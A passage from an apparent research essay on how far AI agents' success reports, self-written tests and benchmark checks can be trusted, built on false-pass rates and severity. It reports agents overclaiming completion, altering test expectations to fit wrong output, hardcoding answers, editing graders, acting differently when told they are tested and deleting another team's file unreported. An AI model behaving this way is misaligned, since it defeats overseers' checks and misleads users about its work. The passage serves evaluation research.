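Most success reports in these benchmarks may well be true, even where their severity is low. The τ²-bench runs in Advani's collection include 8,146 successes and 616 clear false successes. If agents announced every success, 93% of their success reports were true. If they announced only half, the figure is still 87%. These percentages are high mostly because of the base rate, since the agents completed 82% of the tasks. A shop can reasonably accept such a report when a mistake would be easy to correct.

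The rate of false reports also depends on the model. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act in a simulated house, see only camera images and must end each run with a report on the state of the task. A program compared each report with the hidden state of the house. Qwen3.6-27B ended 18% of its runs with a false report, and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, ended 70% of its runs with one. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress.

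Chen and colleagues then told the agents after each action whether an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. With this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer false reports, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting anything, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. Better feedback on its actions can therefore stop an agent from claiming success too early without helping it finish the task.

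The telecom figures suggest a different remedy, which is to let someone else see the end state before the agent closes the job. If the shop's customer could see the payment record during the conversation, they would probably tell the agent at once if it announced a refund it hadn't made. The agent might then correct the mistake or admit that it could not. This would help less with errors the customer has no reason to report, such as a second $60 payment.

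Admissions of failure deserve more weight than claims of success. All 454 "fail" reports in the AppWorld runs were correct, though *CodeActionBench* found some robotics agents that reported failure after succeeding. An evaluator with limited time can usually accept an admission of failure and concentrate on checking claims of success.

A report also becomes more trustworthy when it claims less. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent with the plugin should have reported that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. The test supports this narrower claim, and the user can see what still needs checking.

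Developers have started to measure false completion claims. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe how the company tested the models before release, include scores for such claims. Anthropic also acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

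Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. An agent can learn to write convincing reports if the people or programs grading it during training reward them without checking the work. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still claimed full coverage in 48% of their incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in only 6%.

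## Tests that the agent writes or can see

Coding agents often support a success report with tests they have run on their own work. A test result can be better evidence than the agent's statement alone, because a program can fail a test regardless of what the agent reports. But when the same agent wrote the program and the test, one misunderstanding can put the same mistake in both, and the test will pass.

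Suppose 60% of an agent's faulty programs come from misreading the task and 40% from coding errors. The agent's tests catch 90% of the coding errors but none of the misreadings, because the agent wrote the tests from the same misreading. The tests' false pass rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so a pass has a severity of 0.36. If someone who had read the task correctly wrote tests that caught 90% of each kind of fault, the severity would be 0.90.

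### Evidence used twice

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar problem, whether evidence can support a hypothesis that somebody built to fit it. The philosopher John Worrall holds that evidence supports a hypothesis only if nobody used that evidence to construct it, a requirement called use-novelty. Evidence can meet this requirement even if scientists already knew about it. Astronomers knew about the oddities of Mercury's orbit before general relativity explained them, and Worrall counts that explanation as support at least as strong as the prediction of a new fact. He objects to the creationist account of the fossil record because its proponents had to use the fossils to construct it. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes his argument that fitting the evidence would be too easy a criterion on its own, since a theorist can build any core idea into a theory that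 fits.

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, replies that the requirement is too strict. She discusses an example from two of her critics, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in which Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Marsha uses the reading both to construct her hypothesis and as evidence for it, so her conclusion would have fitted any reading. It is still well supported, because careful use of a tape measure rarely leads to a false conclusion about length.

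Mayo distinguishes the probability that a procedure will produce some hypothesis that fits the data from the probability that it will produce one that fits the data but is false. The first probability is 1 for Marsha's measurement, but only a high value of the second lowers severity. Hitchcock and Sober had argued that Mayo's criterion must either rule out every double use of data or take no account of double use. She answers that it does neither if the tester calculates severity for the whole procedure, including the rule for constructing the hypothesis.

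The same calculation shows what is wrong with other double uses of data. In Mayo's example of optional stopping, a researcher keeps collecting data until a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. With normally distributed data this will happen eventually even if the true value is zero, so the researcher's real error rate is far above the stated 5%. Staley (1996) found a similar pattern in the search for the top quark. He argues that a principle physicists invoked there makes more sense as a demand for a severe test than as a demand for use-novelty, which it resembles.

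For judging an agent's tests, Mayo's question (how often would faulty code pass?) is better than Worrall's (did the agent fit the code and the test to each other?). Worrall's is easier to answer, though, because it only requires reading the trajectory, while estimating how often faulty code would pass requires knowing what faults the code might have.

### A test written after the code

An agent can change the code until the test passes or write the test so that the existing code passes.

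Suppose the shop's agent writes a script for the $60 refund and enters the customer's old account by mistake. It then writes a test that compares the account on the refund with the account named in the script. This test passes whichever account the agent chose, so its severity against a wrong account is 0. A test that compared the account on the refund with the card on the original payment record would fail. The two tests differ in where the expected answer comes from, not in when they were written, since the agent could have written either one after the script. The second test resembles Marsha's tape measure, because the correct answer constrains its result.

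Mayo's (2025) definition of "biasing selection effects" covers cases where someone specifies a test criterion in a way that makes the test's severity too low or impossible to assess. The second problem is common with agents. A user who reads only "all tests passed" can't tell which of the two refund tests the agent wrote.

### How much a passing self-test adds

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' own tests agree with tests the agents can't see. They gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. In each task, the agent builds a feature and then extends its own code in stages. Hidden tests check the new behaviour at every stage, but the agent never learns the results.

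Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own last test run green, meaning that the tests passed. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The ten agents attempted 263 stages each, or 2,630 in total, so the percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Own tests end green | Any other ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | 1,023 | 303 | 1,326 |
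| Hidden tests fail | 918 | 386 | 1,304 |

Taking the hidden tests as the truth, the likelihood ratio follows in three steps:

1. β = 1,023 ÷ 1,326 ≈ 0.77
2. α = 918 ÷ 1,304 ≈ 0.70
3. β ÷ α ≈ 1.1

A green self-test therefore has a severity of about 0.30 and hardly changes the odds that the stage works. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, stages passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time after a green result and 68.1% after a red (failing) one.

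Pooling different agents and tasks could hide a stronger relationship, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same task. The pass rate on the hidden tests averaged 52.9% for green endings and 47.9% for red ones, still a small difference.

The agent's own tests were no less severe after a failed stage than elsewhere. Of all the stages that followed a failure, 22.6% passed the hidden tests, compared with 24.5% of those that ended with the agent's own tests passing. The odds of success therefore rise from 0.226 ÷ 0.774 to 0.245 ÷ 0.755, which is again a factor of about 1.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-tests are least reliable at this point, but success was rarer mostly because agents were building on faulty code. In 94.9% of these stages, they never noticed the earlier error.

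More thorough tests helped only a little. Stages where the agent's checks exercised every stated requirement passed 54.9% of the time, against 42.1% where they exercised only some. A test can exercise a requirement and still check for the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 stages where the agent's checks covered every requirement and ultimately passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34, a specification given to the agent explicitly stated the missed behaviour. In the other 26, the behaviour followed from the specifications or the existing code.

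Self-tests are especially bad at catching some of these failures. In 228 stages, the hidden tests could not compile with the agent's code, most often because the agent had left out a required name or used the wrong types. An agent's own test normally calls a function by whatever name the agent gave it, so the test runs without trouble.

### How self-tests miss errors

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied what goes wrong in such tests. Their agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method of calculating how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted 17 tasks five times each in two agent frameworks, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 failed the researchers' own evaluation. Model judges sorted the failures in the agents' checking into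 six types, and a program could have more than one.

| Weakness in the agent's checking | Share of 249 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations or outputs tested | 73.1% | The agent tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties tested | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole method was right |
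| Test and program shared an error | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter in both |
| Agent adjusted the test or its reading of the result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | An untested change produced an impossible negative value |
| Test too lenient to catch real errors | 4.4% | The allowed error was larger than the expected answer |

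In the last example, GPT-5.6 Luna had to calculate how far a structure moves. If the right answer is 0.001 and the test accepts any error up to 0.01, both zero and an answer ten times too large will pass. Luna's tests passed, but its program failed all six of the researchers' checks.

The 12.0% are the clearest cases of illicit double use. In the example, Kimi K3 had a correct expected value, but its program produced a different one. Kimi K3 recalculated the expected value to match the program, which later failed three of five independent checks. Changing a test is sometimes right, because the test may be wrong, but the agent needs a reason other than the program's output.

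These percentages describe how checking went wrong in failed work, so they don't give a false pass rate. The sorting is also uncertain, because the three judges chose identical labels for only 104 of the 249 cases and a fourth model settled the rest.

The programmer Dan Luu saw similar weaknesses when he asked agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the compression format Zstd. Agents often got the order of a stream of bits backwards. Some tested the order with palindromes, which read the same in both directions, so the faulty program passed. Some agents knew that the order was risky and still chose a palindrome. Luu also told agents to use differential testing, which means comparing separately written versions of a program, but they tended to write the same program twice, with the same bug.

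Writing a good test is partly a separate skill from writing a good program. Hamdi and colleagues asked 15 models to write tests, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected programs they knew to be wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test-writing score, at 82.6%, and the lowest was 34.7%. The score doesn't separate tests that rejected the correct program from tests that accepted a faulty one, so it doesn't show how many of the failed tests were too lenient.

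### First solutions and final ones

Self-tests performed better in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Model judges found the point in each trajectory where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official check on it, which showed whether the solution was correct when the agent began its own checks.

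Agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs. They found no error in 90.3% of the correct solutions (β) and about 38% of the incorrect ones (α). The likelihood ratio (β/α) is therefore about 2.3 and the severity (1 − α) about 0.6, roughly twice the severity of a run that ends with passing tests in FeatureArc.

This difference is easy to miss because the success rates after a passing self-check are almost the same, at 51.5% for first solutions and 52.7% in FeatureArc. But only 32% of all first solutions were correct, whereas half of all FeatureArc stages passed the hidden tests, so the check added about 20 percentage points for first solutions and 2 in FeatureArc.

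The two studies used different tasks, mostly different models and different definitions of a check, any of which could explain the gap. Timing probably matters too. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check of a solution, before the agent had responded to the result, whereas Wang and colleagues looked at the last test result, after the agent had been free to revise its work until the tests passed.

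### Work fitted to a visible check

Revision can improve the work and weaken the test at the same time. In an invented example, an agent runs its tests on 100 patches it has written, and every correct patch passes. It then revises the 30 that failed until they pass too. It properly repairs 18 of them, but changes the other 12 in ways that satisfy the tests without fixing the fault.

| | First version | After revision |
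|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 78 |
| Wrong, and the tests fail | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the tests pass | 10 | 22 |
| Severity of a pass | 0.75 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1 |
| Share of passing patches that are correct | 86% | 78% |

The tests were worth running, because the agent now has 18 more correct patches. But every remaining fault is one that the tests miss, as with the refund agent whose developers used the card check to fix its mistakes. Continuing to use the original severity of 0.75 would be like stopping data collection at a convenient moment and still reporting a 5% error rate. The analogy is imperfect because revising a patch can make it correct, whereas collecting more data doesn't change the true value.

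An agent can fit its code to any test it can see, even one that somebody else wrote. Developers can also fit code to a test when they run an agent many times and keep whichever result passes, or when they train a model by rewarding passes. A training program that used Django's official test as its reward would have rewarded the faulty flush patch as much as the correct ones. If faulty patches of this kind are easier for a model to produce, such training could make them more common.

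Some indirect evidence suggests that better agents' errors are harder for them to catch. In Luo and colleagues' results, the four agents with the best first solutions detected 49% to 58% of their errors, while the other six detected 63% to 72%. The better agents may have already avoided the errors that are easy to detect. These results don't show that training against visible checks lowered the detection rate, and the tasks that strong agents get wrong may be harder to check.

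A check that the agent has never seen avoids this loss of severity, as long as developers don't select for passing it. Keeping the check hidden can take effort. In early runs by Hamdi and colleagues, some agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their working folder, so the researchers isolated the system.

### What self-tests are still good for

Self-tests are much more useful for improving work than for certifying it. When the agents studied by Luo and colleagues found an error in their first solution, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and average accuracy rose from 32% for first solutions to 57% for final ones. Some of that gain may have come from further work unconnected to the checks, but across the ten agents, final accuracy was closely related to success at repair.

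Agents can also learn to check and repair solutions better. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models produce first solutions and a stronger model check and repair them, then trained the smaller models on the stronger model's work. The smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points.

A failing self-test at the end of the work is weaker evidence than one at the start. In FeatureArc, 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test still passed the hidden tests. Agents had probably already fixed many of the failures they considered real. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended this way, they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or older than it. They could have checked whether the failure was older by running the same test on the code from before they started, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%).

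Running a new test on the old code also helps the evaluator judge the test itself. If the test fails before a repair and passes after it, the evaluator knows that it detects the original fault. The palindrome test might never have failed on any version with the bits in the wrong order. The 7.2% does not measure how often agents make this check, because it concerns agents defending a failing result.

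Even a test that failed first may miss a different fault, as Django's official test did. Failing first is weaker evidence when the agent is writing something new, because almost any test fails before the program exists. Luu told one group of agents to use test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a failing test before the code. These agents had failing tests before any substantial code in 67 of 160 runs, while agents given no instructions about testing had them in none of 160. The test-driven group also wrote about twice as many tests, yet fewer of its programs passed all the hidden tests. Many of its tests used trivial inputs, such as four identical streams of data when the hard part was keeping the streams separate.

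What a test can detect matters more than when the agent writes it. Luu found that agents told to test with random inputs mostly generated invalid data, which the program rejected at once. They generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and found real bugs in half of those runs.

Another remedy is to have a different agent do the testing. Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not read its code, and only the tester could approve a submission. In one run, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra then tried other loads and shapes and found errors in two parts of the calculation, which Fable corrected.

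When Astra wrote the programs, 79 of 85 submissions (93%) were correct, compared with 82% when Astra worked alone. When Fable wrote them, 75 of 85 (88%) were correct, compared with 87% when Fable worked alone. The models working alone couldn't run their code, so even the larger gain may come partly from running and revising the program. The tester approved all 16 incorrect submissions. A second agent with its own conversation history doesn't carry over the first agent's earlier assumptions, but the two agents' errors may still not be independent.

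## How often benchmark checks pass work that was not done

The figures for agents' own tests in FeatureArc use the results of the benchmark's hidden tests as ground truth, but hidden tests also have a false pass rate (α). To measure it, researchers need work they know is bad without relying on those tests. Some deliberately submit bad work, and the share that passes is α. Others look for mistakes in work that passed, which gives the share of passes that were wrong. To calculate α from that share, they also need a count of the bad work that failed.

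### Submitting no work at all

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Its passes came from tasks that the benchmark's designers had deliberately made impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses the request, so the check requires an unchanged database, which is also the result when an agent does nothing. In the retail domain, 6% of the tasks were of this kind.

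For this agent, α therefore averages 0.38 over airline tasks and 0.06 over retail tasks. The severity of a pass against doing nothing is 0 if the task is impossible and 1 otherwise, so anyone judging a single passing run needs to know which kind of task it was.

The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes checks for agent tasks. Before comparing it with the official checks, they tested those checks and found that a run with no actions received full marks on 23 of 146 τ²-bench tasks (16%).

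Zhu and colleagues turned findings like these into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Its items on task design include keeping the answers out of agents' reach and using an automatic solver to show that the task is possible. Its items on checks vary with the type of check. For example, a comparison of databases should accept every end state that a correct run could produce and cover the records that should stay the same, which is Abrich's frame condition. The rest of the checklist concerns how developers report results. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their checks, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

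The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws. One of the benchmark's checks searched a log for a certain command without confirming that the command had run. Zhu and colleagues found that this had overstated agents' performance by 32.5%.

### Adding tests to work that has already passed

SWE-bench has the longest history of audits. Its tasks are reported problems in open-source projects, and an agent's repair is accepted if it passes the tests that came with the project's own fix. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 of the tasks that passed the screening.

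Yu and colleagues used a tool called UTBoost to add tests to SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues report that the original tests had passed incorrect repairs on 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%). As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

The 5.2% is the share of tasks on which at least one bad repair passed. This differs from the false pass rate, α, which is the share of bad repairs that passed. If agents submitted 100 bad repairs for each of the 26 tasks, α on those tasks would be 0.01 if one repair per task passed and 1 if all of them did. The count of 26 is also a minimum, because the added tests could miss faults too.

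Stronger testing made a much bigger difference on KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics processors. The benchmark ran each program on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from earlier work and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

An added test can also check for behavior the task did not specify. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a pilot in which an agent wrote 20 short programs, one of which passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. The extended tests required a particular answer for a negative input, which the specification did not cover, so counting that program as a false pass would have been a mistake.

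In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Neither reason concerns tests passing work that was not done. A model that reproduces a repair from its training data has still repaired the program, so the pass is correct, but it is poor evidence that the model could repair an unfamiliar program. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, take the episode as a sign that a single round of human review is not enough to keep a benchmark reliable.

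### Planting small faults

Mutation testing is a standard way to produce bad work in quantity. Programmers take a program they believe to be correct and make many copies, called mutants, each with one small change. For example, they might change a plus sign to a minus, change "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", or delete a line. They then run the tests on each mutant. The share of mutants that fail is the mutation score. If 90 of 100 mutants fail, the tests have an average severity of 0.90 against faults like these.

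The mutation score indicates how well tests catch real faults only under two assumptions, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out in 1978. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults resemble small changes. The coupling effect is that tests that catch small faults also tend to catch more complicated ones.

Sion and April cite evidence that tests that catch more mutants also catch more real faults, but they warn that planted faults may not represent the mistakes coding agents make. For agents, the competent programmer hypothesis seems the weaker of the two assumptions. An agent that misreads its task may write a nearly perfect program for a different task, and no small change to the correct program would produce anything like it.

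Their own results may illustrate the problem. They planted 46 faults in three small web services, such as a room-booking system. Tests that an agent had written for its own version of each service caught 85% of the faults, and tests by a second copy of the same model, without access to the first one's conversation, caught 95%. That gives the self-tests a severity of 0.85, far above the 0.30 for self-tests in FeatureArc. The studies differ in their models and tasks, but in this one all 15 of the agent's final programs also passed the hidden tests, so it had understood every specification and its own tests never had to catch a misreading.

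A mutant can reveal that a test is weak before an agent's work depends on it. Gao in effect created one by removing the explicit flush from Django's own fix, and the altered fix still passed the official test.

The method also works outside programming. In τ²-bench, the reference solution to a task is a list of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues removed one call at a time or shifted one argument to a neighbouring value to produce near-misses that a good check should reject. On 89 of the 146 tasks, the check rejected every near-miss. On another 33, it rejected a run that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near-miss and caught only 53% of them on average. In the remaining 24 tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database.

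Averaged over the first 122 tasks, α is about 0.13 (33 × 0.47 ÷ 122). This figure doesn't describe either group of tasks well.

### When a planted failure is not a failure

Zhang and colleagues altered reference solutions from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work by typing commands, and from TB-Science, a similar benchmark for scientific tasks. For example, they cut scripts short or changed a number in an output file. A small change may leave a solution correct, in which case it should pass the check. They then reviewed the altered solutions that had passed.

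| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Altered solutions | 133 | 146 |
| Failed the official tests | 89 | 100 |
| Passed, and still met every requirement | 34 | 41 |
| Passed, but broke a requirement | 10 | 5 |
| α if every altered solution counts as bad | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| α after the review | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last row assumes that every failed solution was actually bad. Without the review, the tests would have seemed to miss about a third of the planted failures on each benchmark, but they missed only a tenth on one and a twentieth on the other.

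The same problem appeared in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks that Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest they examined. When they removed one line from the correct solution to each task, the solution still received full marks on 50 of 106 tasks. On at least 18 of these, the line was a comment or documentation, so the program worked as before. They therefore rely on a harsher test, in which they removed a whole block of changes. The incomplete solution still received full marks on 36 tasks.

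### What sixty caught failures establish

Suppose an evaluator plants 60 failures in a check's path and the check catches every one. The estimate of α is 0, but a check with a small false pass rate could easily do this well. As with the auditor's 59 correct refunds, a clean record only sets a limit. The largest value of α that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution of

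(1 − α)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which is about 0.049. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that α is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of planted failures gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Planted failures | Wrong passes | Upper limit on α (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The claim "α is below 0.05" has passed with a severity of about 0.95. If the check also passes 95% of good work, its likelihood ratio is at least about 19, so 60 planted failures are enough to support the stronger check used in the base-rate examples.

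The calculation assumes that the 60 failures are independent draws from one population. If the evaluator submits the same faulty program 60 times to a test that always gives the same result, that provides only one observation. The limit also applies only to failures like the ones planted. Suppose the shop plants 20 missing refunds, 20 refunds of $30 and 20 refunds to the old account. The card check would catch all 60 but pass every double payment. Half of the invented agent B's failures are double payments, so the check's α for that agent is 0.50, ten times the limit the evaluator calculated.

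The evaluator could add double payments to the list. That would expose this gap but not gaps that nobody has thought of, so real failures from earlier runs are worth collecting alongside invented ones.

### Reading the trajectories of runs that passed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score alone cannot show whether an agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. By reading trajectories, researchers have found real cases in which agents looked up a benchmark's answers online, returned fixed answers instead of computing them, or changed the code that scored them. Passes obtained in these ways are often called unearned.

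Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with three versions of the instructions. Each task ends when the agent submits a secret string of text, which it is supposed to obtain by breaking into a practice system. Under the ordinary instructions, agents passed 41.5% of the time but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. With 506 runs under each version, these percentages correspond to roughly the following counts:

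| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without cheating | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Not solved without cheating | 78 | 296 | 374 |

About 37% of the passes were unearned. For the claim that the agent solved the task itself, α is 78 ÷ 374, or about 0.21, and a pass has a severity of 0.79. The zero in the table follows from the definition of "solved", so the audit can't show whether any good work was wrongly failed. For the weaker claim that the agent submitted the right string, none of the 78 passes was false. A company that wants to know whether a model can break into systems needs to test the stronger claim.

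Kouremetis also told the agents not to cheat. Under the strictest wording, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still produced unearned passes, and four cheated more than before.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST reported it in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks, and the Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Newer models or different internet access could explain some of the gap. The earlier audits may also have missed cases, since reading a trajectory also has a false pass rate. For rare but damaging behaviour, Kirgis and colleagues recommend searching in a way that misses as few cases as possible, then sorting out the false alarms by hand.

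A pass can be genuine even when parts of the trajectory look bad. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored the agent's working method in 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified. They labelled 122 (10.7%) "Lucky Passes" because the agent had, for example, retried without a plan, broken things it had already repaired, or skipped testing. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

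The 10.7% is not an estimate of α, because these runs passed the same tests as the others and Sahoo and colleagues did not look for additional faults in the repairs. The figure also depends on where they set the threshold for a low score. A lucky pass may still be a poor guide to how the agent will do on the next task, and it may be more likely to involve a hidden fault.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared two ways to catch false passes on programming problems where cheating was easy: having a model judge read the work and adding hidden tests. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. The judge did better than Advani's judges, probably because a program that merely returns stored answers is easier to spot by reading than a misdirected refund.

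An agent's account of its work can still mislead a reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs that a grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first, because the agent described its solution as if it were legitimate. peralice then looked more closely and found that the code used different numbers from the ones the agent had described.

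### Whether the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, news stories reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The stories drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results from the AI security company Gray Swan. It tracks the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

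Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only the free space would have passed the run.

These results compare developers, so they don't directly show that each company's models have improved. They also depend on the scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On the benchmark peralice is helping develop, the same models cheated in about 10% and 30% of runs, respectively.

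Peralice also found signs that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. On one task, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, but the results suggest a real improvement between the two versions on this task. They also give a reason to doubt that a low rate in an obvious test will hold in ordinary use.

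Cheating rates are still high in other settings. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

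When agents cheat less, cheated runs make up a smaller share of failures. If a check missed cheated runs more often than other failures, its false pass rate, α, will fall. Agents will still make honest mistakes, and a check that passes a refund sent to the wrong account will do so whether the agent made an error or took a shortcut.

### Automated audits and their mistakes

Reviewing every check by hand is slow, so researchers have begun using language models to do it. BenchGuard, a system built by Tu and colleagues, gives a model each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment configuration, and the model looks for disagreements between them. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but the script searched the list for a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that followed the instructions would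 have failed.

BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Nine subject experts had earlier helped validate these tasks. Experts had also independently reviewed 50 biology tasks from another benchmark and revised 17 of them. Five models together found 20 of the 24 problems the experts had corrected in those 50 tasks, and the audit cost less than $15.

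The 83.3% is the share of known problems that the auditor found. It doesn't show how many of the auditor's other warnings were real, which Tu and colleagues leave for experts to decide. The audit also lists defects without measuring the false pass rate. A flawed script may affect every run or one in a thousand, and somebody has to submit bad work to find out which.

Zhang and colleagues used a model to audit the checks for 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and it reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. The researchers were able to test 70 of these with actual submissions. The predicted defect appeared in 36 cases and did not appear in 2. The other 32 were inconclusive, mostly because the reference solution itself did not get full marks on the researchers' system. Of the 82 tasks, 27 had a confirmed defect. One task's check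 compared five totals in a table of transactions but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to work that had assigned all of them to "unknown customer".

Most of the possible defects the auditor first flagged were not confirmed, so an unfiltered count would be badly misleading. As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave the auditor one check they had written to be correct and one with a planted defect. It reported nothing for the first and found the defect in the second. This is the right kind of test for an auditor, but two cases are too few to put a useful limit on its error rates.

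A bug in the software that runs an audit can also distort its results. Sion and April counted a test as invalid if it failed on a program known to be correct, and 323 of the tests written by their verifying agents did. They later discovered that their harness, the program that ran the tests, had called every test without its inputs, so tests that needed inputs crashed even on correct programs. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323, leaving 41 tests that were actually invalid.

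The agents whose programs were being tested had noticed the defect. In one run, an agent replied that the failures came from how the tests were called, and left its program unchanged. Sion and April recommend that a harness reject evidence it cannot run instead of recording it as a failure. The main comparison still holds, because they had already excluded invalid tests from the count of planted faults caught.

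### Checks that fail good work

The same defect can also make a check fail good work. All 15 final programs in Sion and April's study were correct. If one failed test had been enough to block a release, the most thorough set of verifying tests would have blocked 14 of them, and 8 even after the harness was repaired. The true pass rate, β, was therefore 1 in 15 before the repair and 7 in 15 after it. The study could not measure how many bad programs such a gate would stop, because the agent never produced one.

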